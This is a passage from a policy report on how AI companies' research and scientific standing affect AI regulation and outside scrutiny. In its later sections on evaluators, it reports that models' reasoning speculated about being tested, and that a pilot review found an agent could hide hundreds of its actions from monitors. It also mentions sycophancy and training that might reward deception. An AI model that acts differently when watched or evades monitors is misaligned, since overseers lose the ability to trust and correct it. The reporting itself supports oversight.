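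Standard checks for poor methods did not explain the difference. A sponsor can run a careful trial but compare its drug with a weak alternative, or measure an outcome that the drug is likely to improve. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Almost all reported only surrogate outcomes, which are measured in place of illness or death. Of the 95 trials that declared industry funding, only 20 disclosed what the sponsor had done. AI benchmarks also use surrogates, such as refusals in a test in place of harm prevented in the world.

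More recent figures show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The comparison includes no fully independent trials. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may also fund trials alone when they already have good reason to expect success.

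There are good reasons to expect something similar in AI. Developers choose the tests, the comparison models and the results they publish, and they face less outside review than drug companies do. But while a drugmaker wants its drug to work, it is much harder to say which result suits an AI company. Anthropic might gain from finding that a model is dangerous, which helps its case for regulation, or from finding that it is safe, which helps sales.

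Critics suspect companies of opposite biases. Sacks thinks they exaggerate danger, while a policy manager interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought they had business incentives to make their models seem "extremely robust". Nobody can measure a funding effect if every possible result counts as favourable to the company.

Researchers could avoid this problem by testing narrower predictions. They could compare developers' claims about their own models' safeguards with outside testers' findings, or check whether companies judge rivals' models more harshly than independent testers do. Anthropic's unfavourable tests of DeepSeek's R1, which it reported to Congress, would be a good case for the second comparison. Nobody appears to have made such comparisons on a scale close to that of the Cochrane review, so its 27 percent figure shouldn't be applied to AI research.

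### OpenAI's economists

The best-known dispute over what a developer lets its researchers publish concerns jobs. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic damage AI might do. The sources said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the company's economic research team, including Tom Cunningham, who left in September. According to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, he wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED. He went to work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

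Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in an internal memo. He wrote that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was both a research institution and "an actor in the world," people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes, and it should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems. OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. He said the work helped the public understand both AI's benefits and the disruption it might cause, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

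OpenAI's reply doesn't resolve the question, because a team can grow while avoiding unwelcome subjects. Kwon's argument reasonably describes what a company owes the public, but it would be a poor rule for deciding what to publish. Economists may be able to measure job losses years before anyone knows how to prevent them, and lawmakers would need those measurements in the meantime.

The accusation's sources were anonymous, and in the accounts by eWeek and Gizmodo they don't identify a particular study that OpenAI blocked. Researchers and managers also often disagree about whether a paper is ready. The reasons to take the accusation seriously are Cunningham's message, the number of sources, and Kwon's decision to answer the concerns in writing.

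The team's place in the company is also a concern, because Chatterji reported to Lehane, the company's chief lobbyist, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Chatterji's team had recently published a finding that AI saved the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The economists answered to someone whose job was to persuade governments, as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team did before 2026. However, Anthropic's policy staff could make more use of alarming results, while OpenAI's could make more use of encouraging ones.

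There were earlier complaints about publication at OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who led its policy research and later its team on readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024. He wrote that so many people reviewed the company's output that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team and moving its economic researchers to Chatterji, and that Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Brundage's complaint is stronger evidence of restrictive review at OpenAI than the anonymous accounts because he put his name to it, but it doesn't show that the reviewers were trying to hide bad news.

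### Permission to publish and permission to criticise

Other developers restrict their researchers too. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues write that scientists at technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Abdalla and Abdalla describe leaked documents showing that Google required researchers working on certain subjects to consult its policy and public relations teams, and told scientists to "strike a positive tone". Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, lost her job in 2020 after refusing to withdraw a paper on the problems of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

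Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children using its apps and virtual reality headsets. They said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletion of data would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the employees are right, a rule requiring companies to publish their findings would not have been enough, because some of the data would never have been collected.

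Some secrecy is justified. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing certain safety methods could help people defeat them, and that research that makes a model safer may also help a competitor. Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and cite reporting that competition may have been the reason. Lawmakers can learn more from knowing who approves a paper, and on what grounds, than from knowing that an approval rule exists, because the same rule could let a security team remove attack instructions to protect the public or let a public relations team soften a conclusion to protect the company.

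Restrictions can continue after a researcher leaves. From at least 2019, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The practice became public in May 2024 because Kokotajlo refused to sign and told Vox about it. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the terms. Two months later, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. These terms matter because former employees are among the few people who could tell lawmakers that a company had held back a study.

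### The bad news companies did publish

Developers publish some unfavourable findings, which supply much of the evidence in their critics' papers. Strauss and colleagues cite a study by Anthropic researchers, who found that people sometimes preferred a well-written, flattering answer to a correct one. Training on human feedback, which the industry relies on, can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic. Google DeepMind researchers tested models for several dangerous abilities and rated persuasion as the most worrying. Microsoft's staff published lessons from attacking about 100 of the company's own AI products.

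While OpenAI's economists were complaining about restrictions on their research, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warning that AI could eliminate a large share of white-collar jobs. His warnings were forecasts rather than research that his staff had fought to publish, but they show that a developer can discuss job losses openly.

These cases show that people who work for a developer can publish findings that harm it. They are weaker evidence that developers don't release findings selectively. Sycophancy affects every company that trains on human feedback, so a paper about it gives customers little reason to switch to a rival. Publishing a study that showed one company's safeguards worked worse than its competitors' would do that company more harm. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues noticed a similar gap at Facebook, which published a study of a measure that appeared to reduce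 hate speech. They knew of no published Facebook study of a measure that had failed, although they thought the company had probably tried several.

OpenAI's report on its failed monitoring before the Hugging Face attack is the kind of disclosure that was missing at Facebook, but OpenAI wrote it after the attack had become public. A company that reported failures in its safeguards before anyone was harmed would give better evidence that its researchers were free to publish such findings. Even then, outsiders would need a list of the studies it had started to estimate how much it was withholding.

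## Whether credentials and scientific form sway policymakers

A company can choose what its scientists study and publish and still fail to persuade legislators. To show that scientific standing affects AI policy, researchers would need evidence that policymakers gave a claim more weight because of who made it or how scientific it looked, and then acted differently. Most published work documents companies' attempts to influence policy without measuring the effects of those attempts.

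### What interviews and news reports can show

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with policy experts from government, research and civil society, held in January and February 2024. The experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, and advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, in 13. In ten interviews, they raised academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence policymakers. In nine, they raised information management, in which companies withhold facts or release them selectively.

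A subtler channel, which Wei and colleagues call status, came up in seven interviews. The idea comes from James Kwak, who argued in his work on financial regulation that policymakers are more likely to adopt a view when they think its advocate has high social, economic or intellectual status. A legislator might defer to a witness known as a technical expert, or want to be associated with the head of a fashionable company. One interviewee described officials wanting to be near "the cool tech CEO".

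Appeals to status can reassure policymakers about AI as well as alarm them. The interviewees said that executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as "old" and praised the "builders", who supposedly weren't afraid of AI because they understood it.

The influence of an expert's status is hard to separate from the influence of the evidence the expert presents. When a scientist's good evidence changes a legislator's mind, status has swayed her only if the same evidence from someone less eminent would have persuaded her less. A former congressional staffer described a hearing at which former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave Congress useful information based on real expertise, mixed with points that suited the company. Someone watching could not easily tell which part of the testimony persuaded legislators,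 or why.

One interviewed expert thought companies preferred to argue in the "technical weeds", and compared this to debating the military using its own statistics. The company knows more about the numbers and can always produce new ones. A political question in which many groups have a stake then becomes one for specialists, and groups without specialists drop out. Wei and colleagues add that technical discussion can improve a rule, so a company that offers it isn't necessarily trying to obstruct the rule.

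These counts show which kinds of influence experts notice, but they are weak evidence of how strong each kind is. Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of mechanisms before asking which mattered most, which may have prompted some of the answers. They approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Only two of the interviews were with a current or former congressional staffer, so most of the experts were describing what they believed other people were thinking. Most of the experts did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy.

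In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of influence and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

The articles contain little sign that companies relied on superior expertise. The most common arguments against regulation were that it stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it amounts to red tape (15). The argument that lawmakers misunderstand the technology was among the rarer. News reports may miss what companies say in private, but these articles suggest that economic arguments deserve at least as much attention as scientific ones.

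The total of 249 depends heavily on judgment. Two members of the team labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one mechanism in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then settled their disagreements by discussion. Discussion can correct simple mistakes, such as a missed passage, but two new readers would probably not arrive at the same 249 on their own.

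The choice of articles mattered too. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the private forum but only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. The list of mechanisms also includes breaking existing privacy or copyright law, which may be a serious wrong without being a way of influencing policy. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results can't show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. Even so, they call capture an emergency, a stronger conclusion than a count of labels can support.

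### Who gets to speak

Scientists' credentials can sway senators at a hearing only if scientists testify. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and listed the witnesses by affiliation. Her article gives the total as 21 witnesses in one place and 16 in another, so the counts here are taken from her list. The first five hearings had 17 witnesses. Eight worked for technology companies, and she placed two others, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, in both academia and industry. The rest were academics, media representatives and one state official.

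Of the eight witnesses from technology companies, one each came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM. The other three came from small firms and testified at a hearing on election deepfakes. Witnesses at the sixth hearing, on insiders' perspectives, included Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member. Industry was therefore well represented, but the developers were not the only ones to testify. One subcommittee is a small sample, and no published count appears to cover witnesses' employers across all congressional hearings on AI.

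Leach argues that senators took up the industry's claims and dropped the caveats. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that OpenAI hoped to build tools that might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the second, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Claims about dangers can also lose their caveats, as when some newspapers repeated Amodei's warning about biological weapons without its conditions.

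But similar words don't prove that a senator learned them from a witness. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Leach pairs this remark with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image. Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have taken it from Dally's testimony. He may have picked it up from the industry elsewhere, or used a familiar phrase.

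In one case at the same hearings, eminent scientists failed to persuade. Bengio and Stuart Russell had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. When both testified, Blumenthal acknowledged that experts had called for a pause but said "I don't think it's going to happen" and compared AI to a gold rush. He respected their expertise but evidently did not accept their remedy, perhaps because he thought commercial competition made it impossible.

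The press also quotes companies often. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI in which corporate figures were by far the most quoted, and no representative of civil society was among the 25 most quoted people or organisations. In another study they cite, 67 percent of the New York Times' quotations came from representatives of commercial technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. Reporters tended to describe industry insiders as experts and civil society representatives as sceptics. The figures in Birhane and colleagues' summary do not separate companies' scientists from their executives. They are evidence that companies have access to the press, and perhaps that reporters give people in the industry status, but readers may still disbelieve what they read.

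### What polls and experiments leave open

Americans say they trust independent scientists on AI more than they trust the chief executives of AI companies. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,501+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reported a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults in May 2026. Fifty-four percent trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, compared with 36 percent for Congress. Only 13 percent trusted the chief executives a lot, and 34 percent didn't trust them at all.

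When the choice was between two people, the gap was smaller. Asked whose judgment they would trust more on AI regulation, 34 percent chose their member of Congress, 26 percent chose an AI company's chief executive, and 40 percent weren't sure. Among people who used AI several times a day, 44 percent chose the chief executive and 34 percent chose their member of Congress. The network released the poll on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. That is a conflict of interest, though most of these results don't make the sponsors look good.

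Other surveys also found low trust in the industry. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), more people distrusted than trusted AI companies, but the same was true of every other institution in the survey.

Scientific credentials may be less persuasive in AI than in other fields. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes a national survey in which Americans rated AI scientists below climate scientists and scientists in general. The main reason was doubt about AI scientists' prudence, particularly a belief that their work was causing unintended consequences. The ratings did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became more familiar. Views of AI scientists were less politically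 divided than views of the other two groups, so both parties might at least listen to a scientist's warning about AI.

The Annenberg survey did not separate company scientists from university scientists, and no published poll appears to have measured trust in AI companies' scientists specifically. A company researcher might benefit from the public's relatively high trust in independent scientists or suffer from its low trust in chief executives.

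The public seems to want science in the debate. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and asked how future public debate about AI policy should be divided. On average, respondents would give 57 percent of it to science and 42 percent to the public's values. A company that presents its case as research therefore offers something people say they want, but the survey can't show whether this makes them more likely to believe the company's case.

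To test whether a warning's source affects how far readers believe it, researchers could attribute the same warning about AI at random to a company, a university or a government agency. Because the wording would be identical, only the source could explain a difference in belief between the groups. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar experiment. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock social media post about a risk from AI. The post was attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies, and described either a visible or an invisible risk. Participants then rated its credibility and answered questions about their trust in AI and in science.

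Zhang released the raw data without a summary of the results. With about 106 people for each source, the experiment could detect a moderate difference in credibility but might well miss a small one. Participants were members of the Chinese public, who may regard governments and companies very differently than Americans do.

No published experiment appears to have given legislators or their staff the same AI warning attributed to different sources. Unlike most of the public, lawmakers have advisers, hear from opponents and know they may have to defend a vote, so they might be less swayed by a company's credentials. They might also rely on credentials more, because they have so little time.

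### When eminent scientists disagree

The debate over California's SB 1047 shows why credentials alone can't settle an argument. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a letter supporting the bill in August 2024. Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it. Li warned that it would hurt open-source developers and academic research, and Ng argued that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, so a lawmaker who wanted to follow the most distinguished scientist could not have chosen between them.

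The award shows that all three understand neural networks extremely well, which is relevant to whether future models could become dangerous. It is much weaker evidence that they know whether a legal duty to test models would drive start-ups out of California, a question on which an economist or a lawyer might know more. Much of the dispute was about policy questions like this one, although the public often heard it as a disagreement about how dangerous future models could be.

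Commercial ties were more common among the bill's opponents. LeCun worked for Meta, and Li's company, World Labs, had investment from Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill. Ng ran a fund that starts AI companies and sat on Amazon's board. Hinton had left Google in 2023, partly to speak freely about AI's dangers. Bengio led an academic institute, though Leach's list also connects him with industry. These ties don't show that anyone was insincere. Hinton and Bengio also had reputations at stake, since they had publicly warned of catastrophe.

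A scientist's opposition to a bill should count for less if their company has a financial stake in defeating it. Suppose a lawmaker thinks a bill is equally likely to be good or bad. An independent scientist would oppose 90 percent of bad bills and, by mistake, 20 percent of good ones. If that scientist opposes this bill, the lawmaker should think it about 82 percent likely to be bad, because 90 of every 110 such objections would be to bad bills. A scientist whose company stands to lose money might oppose 90 percent of bad bills and 60 percent of good ones, so their opposition should raise the estimate only to 60 percent.

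In this example, a conflict of interest makes an opinion less informative, but the opinion is still some evidence for the position it supports. Nobody knows the real percentages for Li, Ng or LeCun, so a lawmaker could justify discounting their opposition somewhat but not ignoring it. Five scientists' opinions may also provide less evidence than five independent opinions would, because scientists who have read the same papers and talked to each other tend to make the same mistakes. A lawmaker would learn more from each scientist's reasons, whose merit doesn't depend on the scientist's employer.

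Surveys of experts can show whether a few famous names represent their field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a large survey of AI researchers in which roughly 40 percent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent, so serious concern was common but far from universal. The paper's own survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could mean that learning about the risks makes people worry, or equally that people who already worry choose to read the research. A single survey can't separate the two explanations.

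A panel can also reduce the influence of company employees. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 participants were mostly from universities and other research organisations. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, about 4 percent of those who gave an employer. Choosing a panel still involves deciding whose expertise counts, as choosing a hearing witness does. Almost all the participants had spent at least two years working on AI risk, so the panel may have leaned towards people who think the risks are serious.

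The outcome of SB 1047 doesn't show which scientists had more influence. The legislature passed the bill over the objections of Li, Ng and LeCun, and Governor Newsom then vetoed it even though Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI and Meta also lobbied against the bill, and Newsom had his own political and economic reasons for the veto.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and two other prominent academics would help the state develop safeguards for AI. Their working group published a report in June 2025, and SB 53, which became law that autumn, drew on its recommendations. The link between scientific standing and legislation is much clearer here than with an open letter, because the governor gave the scientists an official task and the legislature could use their text. But this doesn't clearly show that credentials change minds, since Newsom chose his advisers after he had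 made his decision, and he may have chosen them partly because their standing would help him defend it. Although Li had opposed the vetoed bill, the group's report did not argue against all regulation, and it supported more transparency from developers.

### The change after Mythos

The American policy debate changed noticeably after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The best evidence that the announcement had an effect is Lori Trahan's statement that it led her to support a preemption bill. But her statement doesn't show whether Anthropic's scientific standing influenced her. The announcement combined a technical report, a decision to withhold a product, a programme involving well-known companies and heavy press coverage, any of which could have persuaded her. Politicians also have reasons to describe a change of position as a response to new facts, even when negotiations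 or party strategy contributed to it.

David Sacks's reaction suggests that the finding mattered more than the source's standing. He repeated his charge of scare tactics but accepted that the threat was serious. If officials judged claims mainly by their opinion of the source, Sacks should have been among the last to accept this one. He may have been moved by the possibility of attacks on banks, by officials who had seen more than the public, or by the political danger of ignoring a warning that might prove true.

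Senator Mark Warner's argument for mandatory testing also suggests that demonstrations may persuade policymakers more than credentials do, at least for abilities that an agency can test. He could cite the National Security Agency's own trial of Mythos, so he didn't have to rely on the credentials of Anthropic's staff. Lawmakers can't yet test a forecast of what AI might do in five years, so they may have little to judge it by except the forecaster's reputation.

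These are a few prominent reactions, chosen because they were public. Comparing policy discussions before and after April can't remove the influence of other events, such as OpenAI's release of capable models and the approaching midterm elections.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had few of the credentials that impress lawmakers at a hearing. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, when he resigned on September 8, 2026. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes his claim that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. He said that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει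 όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he considered Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but thought no company could develop superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Coxon had authority because he had worked at both companies and gave up his job. Leaving made it harder to dismiss him as a salesman, the usual objection to warnings from company scientists, but it didn't make his predictions more accurate. His statements about private conversations are useful evidence that some colleagues were afraid, but outsiders can't check how many, and researchers' fear doesn't show how great the danger is.

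Evan Hubinger, a more senior scientist who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Insider.gr reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He was well placed to know whether Anthropic had a plan, and admitting that it did not was awkward for the company. The percentage was a personal judgment, but a lawmaker could easily mistake it for a research result because it is a number and comes from the head of a scientific team.

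The posts reached a very large audience, and Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) described a debate among AI researchers about safety and oversight. The posts' effect on policy is much harder to find. Amodei's essay on slowing development followed within days, but in July he had already signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It said industry and government might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks. The employees' petition and the attack on Hugging Face had also come before Coxon's posts.

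The Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety stalled within three weeks of Coxon's resignation. They might have stalled sooner without the public alarm, but nobody has documented a vote or a clause that changed because of him. A statement like Trahan's, in which a legislator named the resignation as the reason for supporting a bill, would be better evidence of influence than any number of views.

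## Whether company research takes the place of outside scrutiny

Coxon's warnings drew on what he had seen inside two AI companies, and lawmakers had few ways to check them without those companies' help. Company research could make this problem worse by displacing outside scrutiny. Officials who already have a company's results may see no need to pay for their own tests, outsiders may adopt the company's tests because everyone quotes them, and the company decides who gets access to its models. But it could instead encourage outside scrutiny, because a published claim gives outsiders something specific to check.

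If company research takes the place of outside scrutiny, outsiders would likely examine mostly what companies ask them to, publish what companies allow, and rarely be the first to report problems. Government testing would likely fall behind as companies publish more. If company research leads to more scrutiny, independent checks would likely follow company reports and sometimes contradict them, and lawmakers would start to hear from the people who did the checks. Both could be true, since a company might welcome checks on one claim and prevent checks on another.

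### Testing with and without permission

Anyone can try a released model, but the terms of service may forbid the most useful tests. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, and the company may treat the request as misuse. In 2024 more than 200 researchers signed an open letter about this problem. According to 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI*, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited such research. Companies could suspend a researcher's account, usually with no formal way to appeal, and that risk alone might deter someone who needed the account for other work.

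The signatories wanted a safe harbour, a promise that companies would not ban or sue people who tested their products in good faith. They also wanted a proper channel for reporting what they found. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance said only "gotcha" moments had any effect, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*.

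*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, borrows from software security, where companies often invite outsiders to report flaws. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a trick that defeats one developer's safeguards often works on other models too. A company can withdraw its promise not to sue, so protection written into law, which Bommasani and colleagues also wanted, would be more reliable.

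Companies can choose to make exceptions to their access limits for safety research. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, but still let OpenAI use the model for safety evaluation, according to Liberal.gr's Greek account of the dispute, *Techcrunch*.

Legal protection would do little for anyone who wants to test a model before its release, because that requires an invitation and usually a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts. Evaluators could use their work in noncommercial research, but they had to submit it to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing. The contracts treated their own terms and the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offered to pay all its outside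 assessors regardless of their findings, though some declined.

These terms were still much the same in June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR the final model, its unedited reasoning, and a version without some of the safeguards. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. Lawyers may need to protect trade secrets, but a communications team is also responsible for the company's reputation, so its approval is harder to justify. Because METR disclosed the arrangement, readers can at least take it into account.

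Companies also cite tests by outside groups as a credential. In a submission quoted in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI wrote that METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes "add an additional layer of validation". An official reading this might assume the inspection was independent, not knowing that the company could require evaluators to get its approval before publishing.

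Sometimes outsiders check a company's method instead of running their own test. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers could repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked evaluators to review its procedure and results. OpenAI had chosen the question itself, but the evaluators' recommendations led it to improve the procedure. It published its reasons for rejecting some of them.

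### Evaluators inside the companies

By 2026 many evaluators thought that testing a finished model was not enough. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Models were also getting better at recognising tests. Apollo Research (2026) noted that the written reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had included speculation that they might be in a test. If signs of a test lead a model to behave well, a good score is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

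Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, could examine training records and internal incidents as well as the finished model. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised evaluators this access and control over what they published. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

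The companies reasonably worried that evaluators might carry secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and stopping anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But some trade secrets are also evidence about risk. Details of how a company trained a model could help a competitor copy it, and could also show whether the training rewarded deception.

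By mid-November both companies had announced terms:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research (six staff), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | A specific task for each assessor |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data, records and staff; no access to internal Slack messages |
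| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may publicly dispute a redaction | Confidential information; Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |
| Veto or delay | No veto | OpenAI may request delays; Apollo needs confirmation before publishing what staff tell it |
| Payment | METR takes no payment for assessments that name a company, but uses free model access | OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment, whatever the result |

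Anthropic's terms are clearly better for the public, but they apply to only one organisation. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's chapter on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards. That may be a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also means an evaluator must please the company to some extent before it can criticise the company freely.

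METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the hidden material, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This safeguard is useful because readers can learn that METR objected even though they can't see what Anthropic removed, so hiding an embarrassing finding would do Anthropic some harm.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* noted that the company considered the comparison imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners answer to a regulator with legal powers over the bank, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raised a more practical objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants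 independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thought six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably leave some things unreviewed, but he still preferred the arrangement to none.

OpenAI's programme is much further from what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's researchers may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Von Arx thought interviews were important because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no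 standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. If it can't see the logs and OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes what Apollo can publish depend heavily on which records it can see.

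The tasks are narrow too. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

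Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were harsher. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's original pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had ostensibly fired the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. OpenAI may have had good grounds for the firings, and the three have an obvious grievance. But if employees believe that talking to evaluators could get them fired, they may say little even to an evaluator who has permission to interview them.

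Still, the terms had improved since the summer, when METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring between July 21 and August 11. OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them computers that never left the premises. It received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, but they did publish their most important finding, that an agent could have hidden hundreds of its actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

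### Company-chosen auditors and government testers

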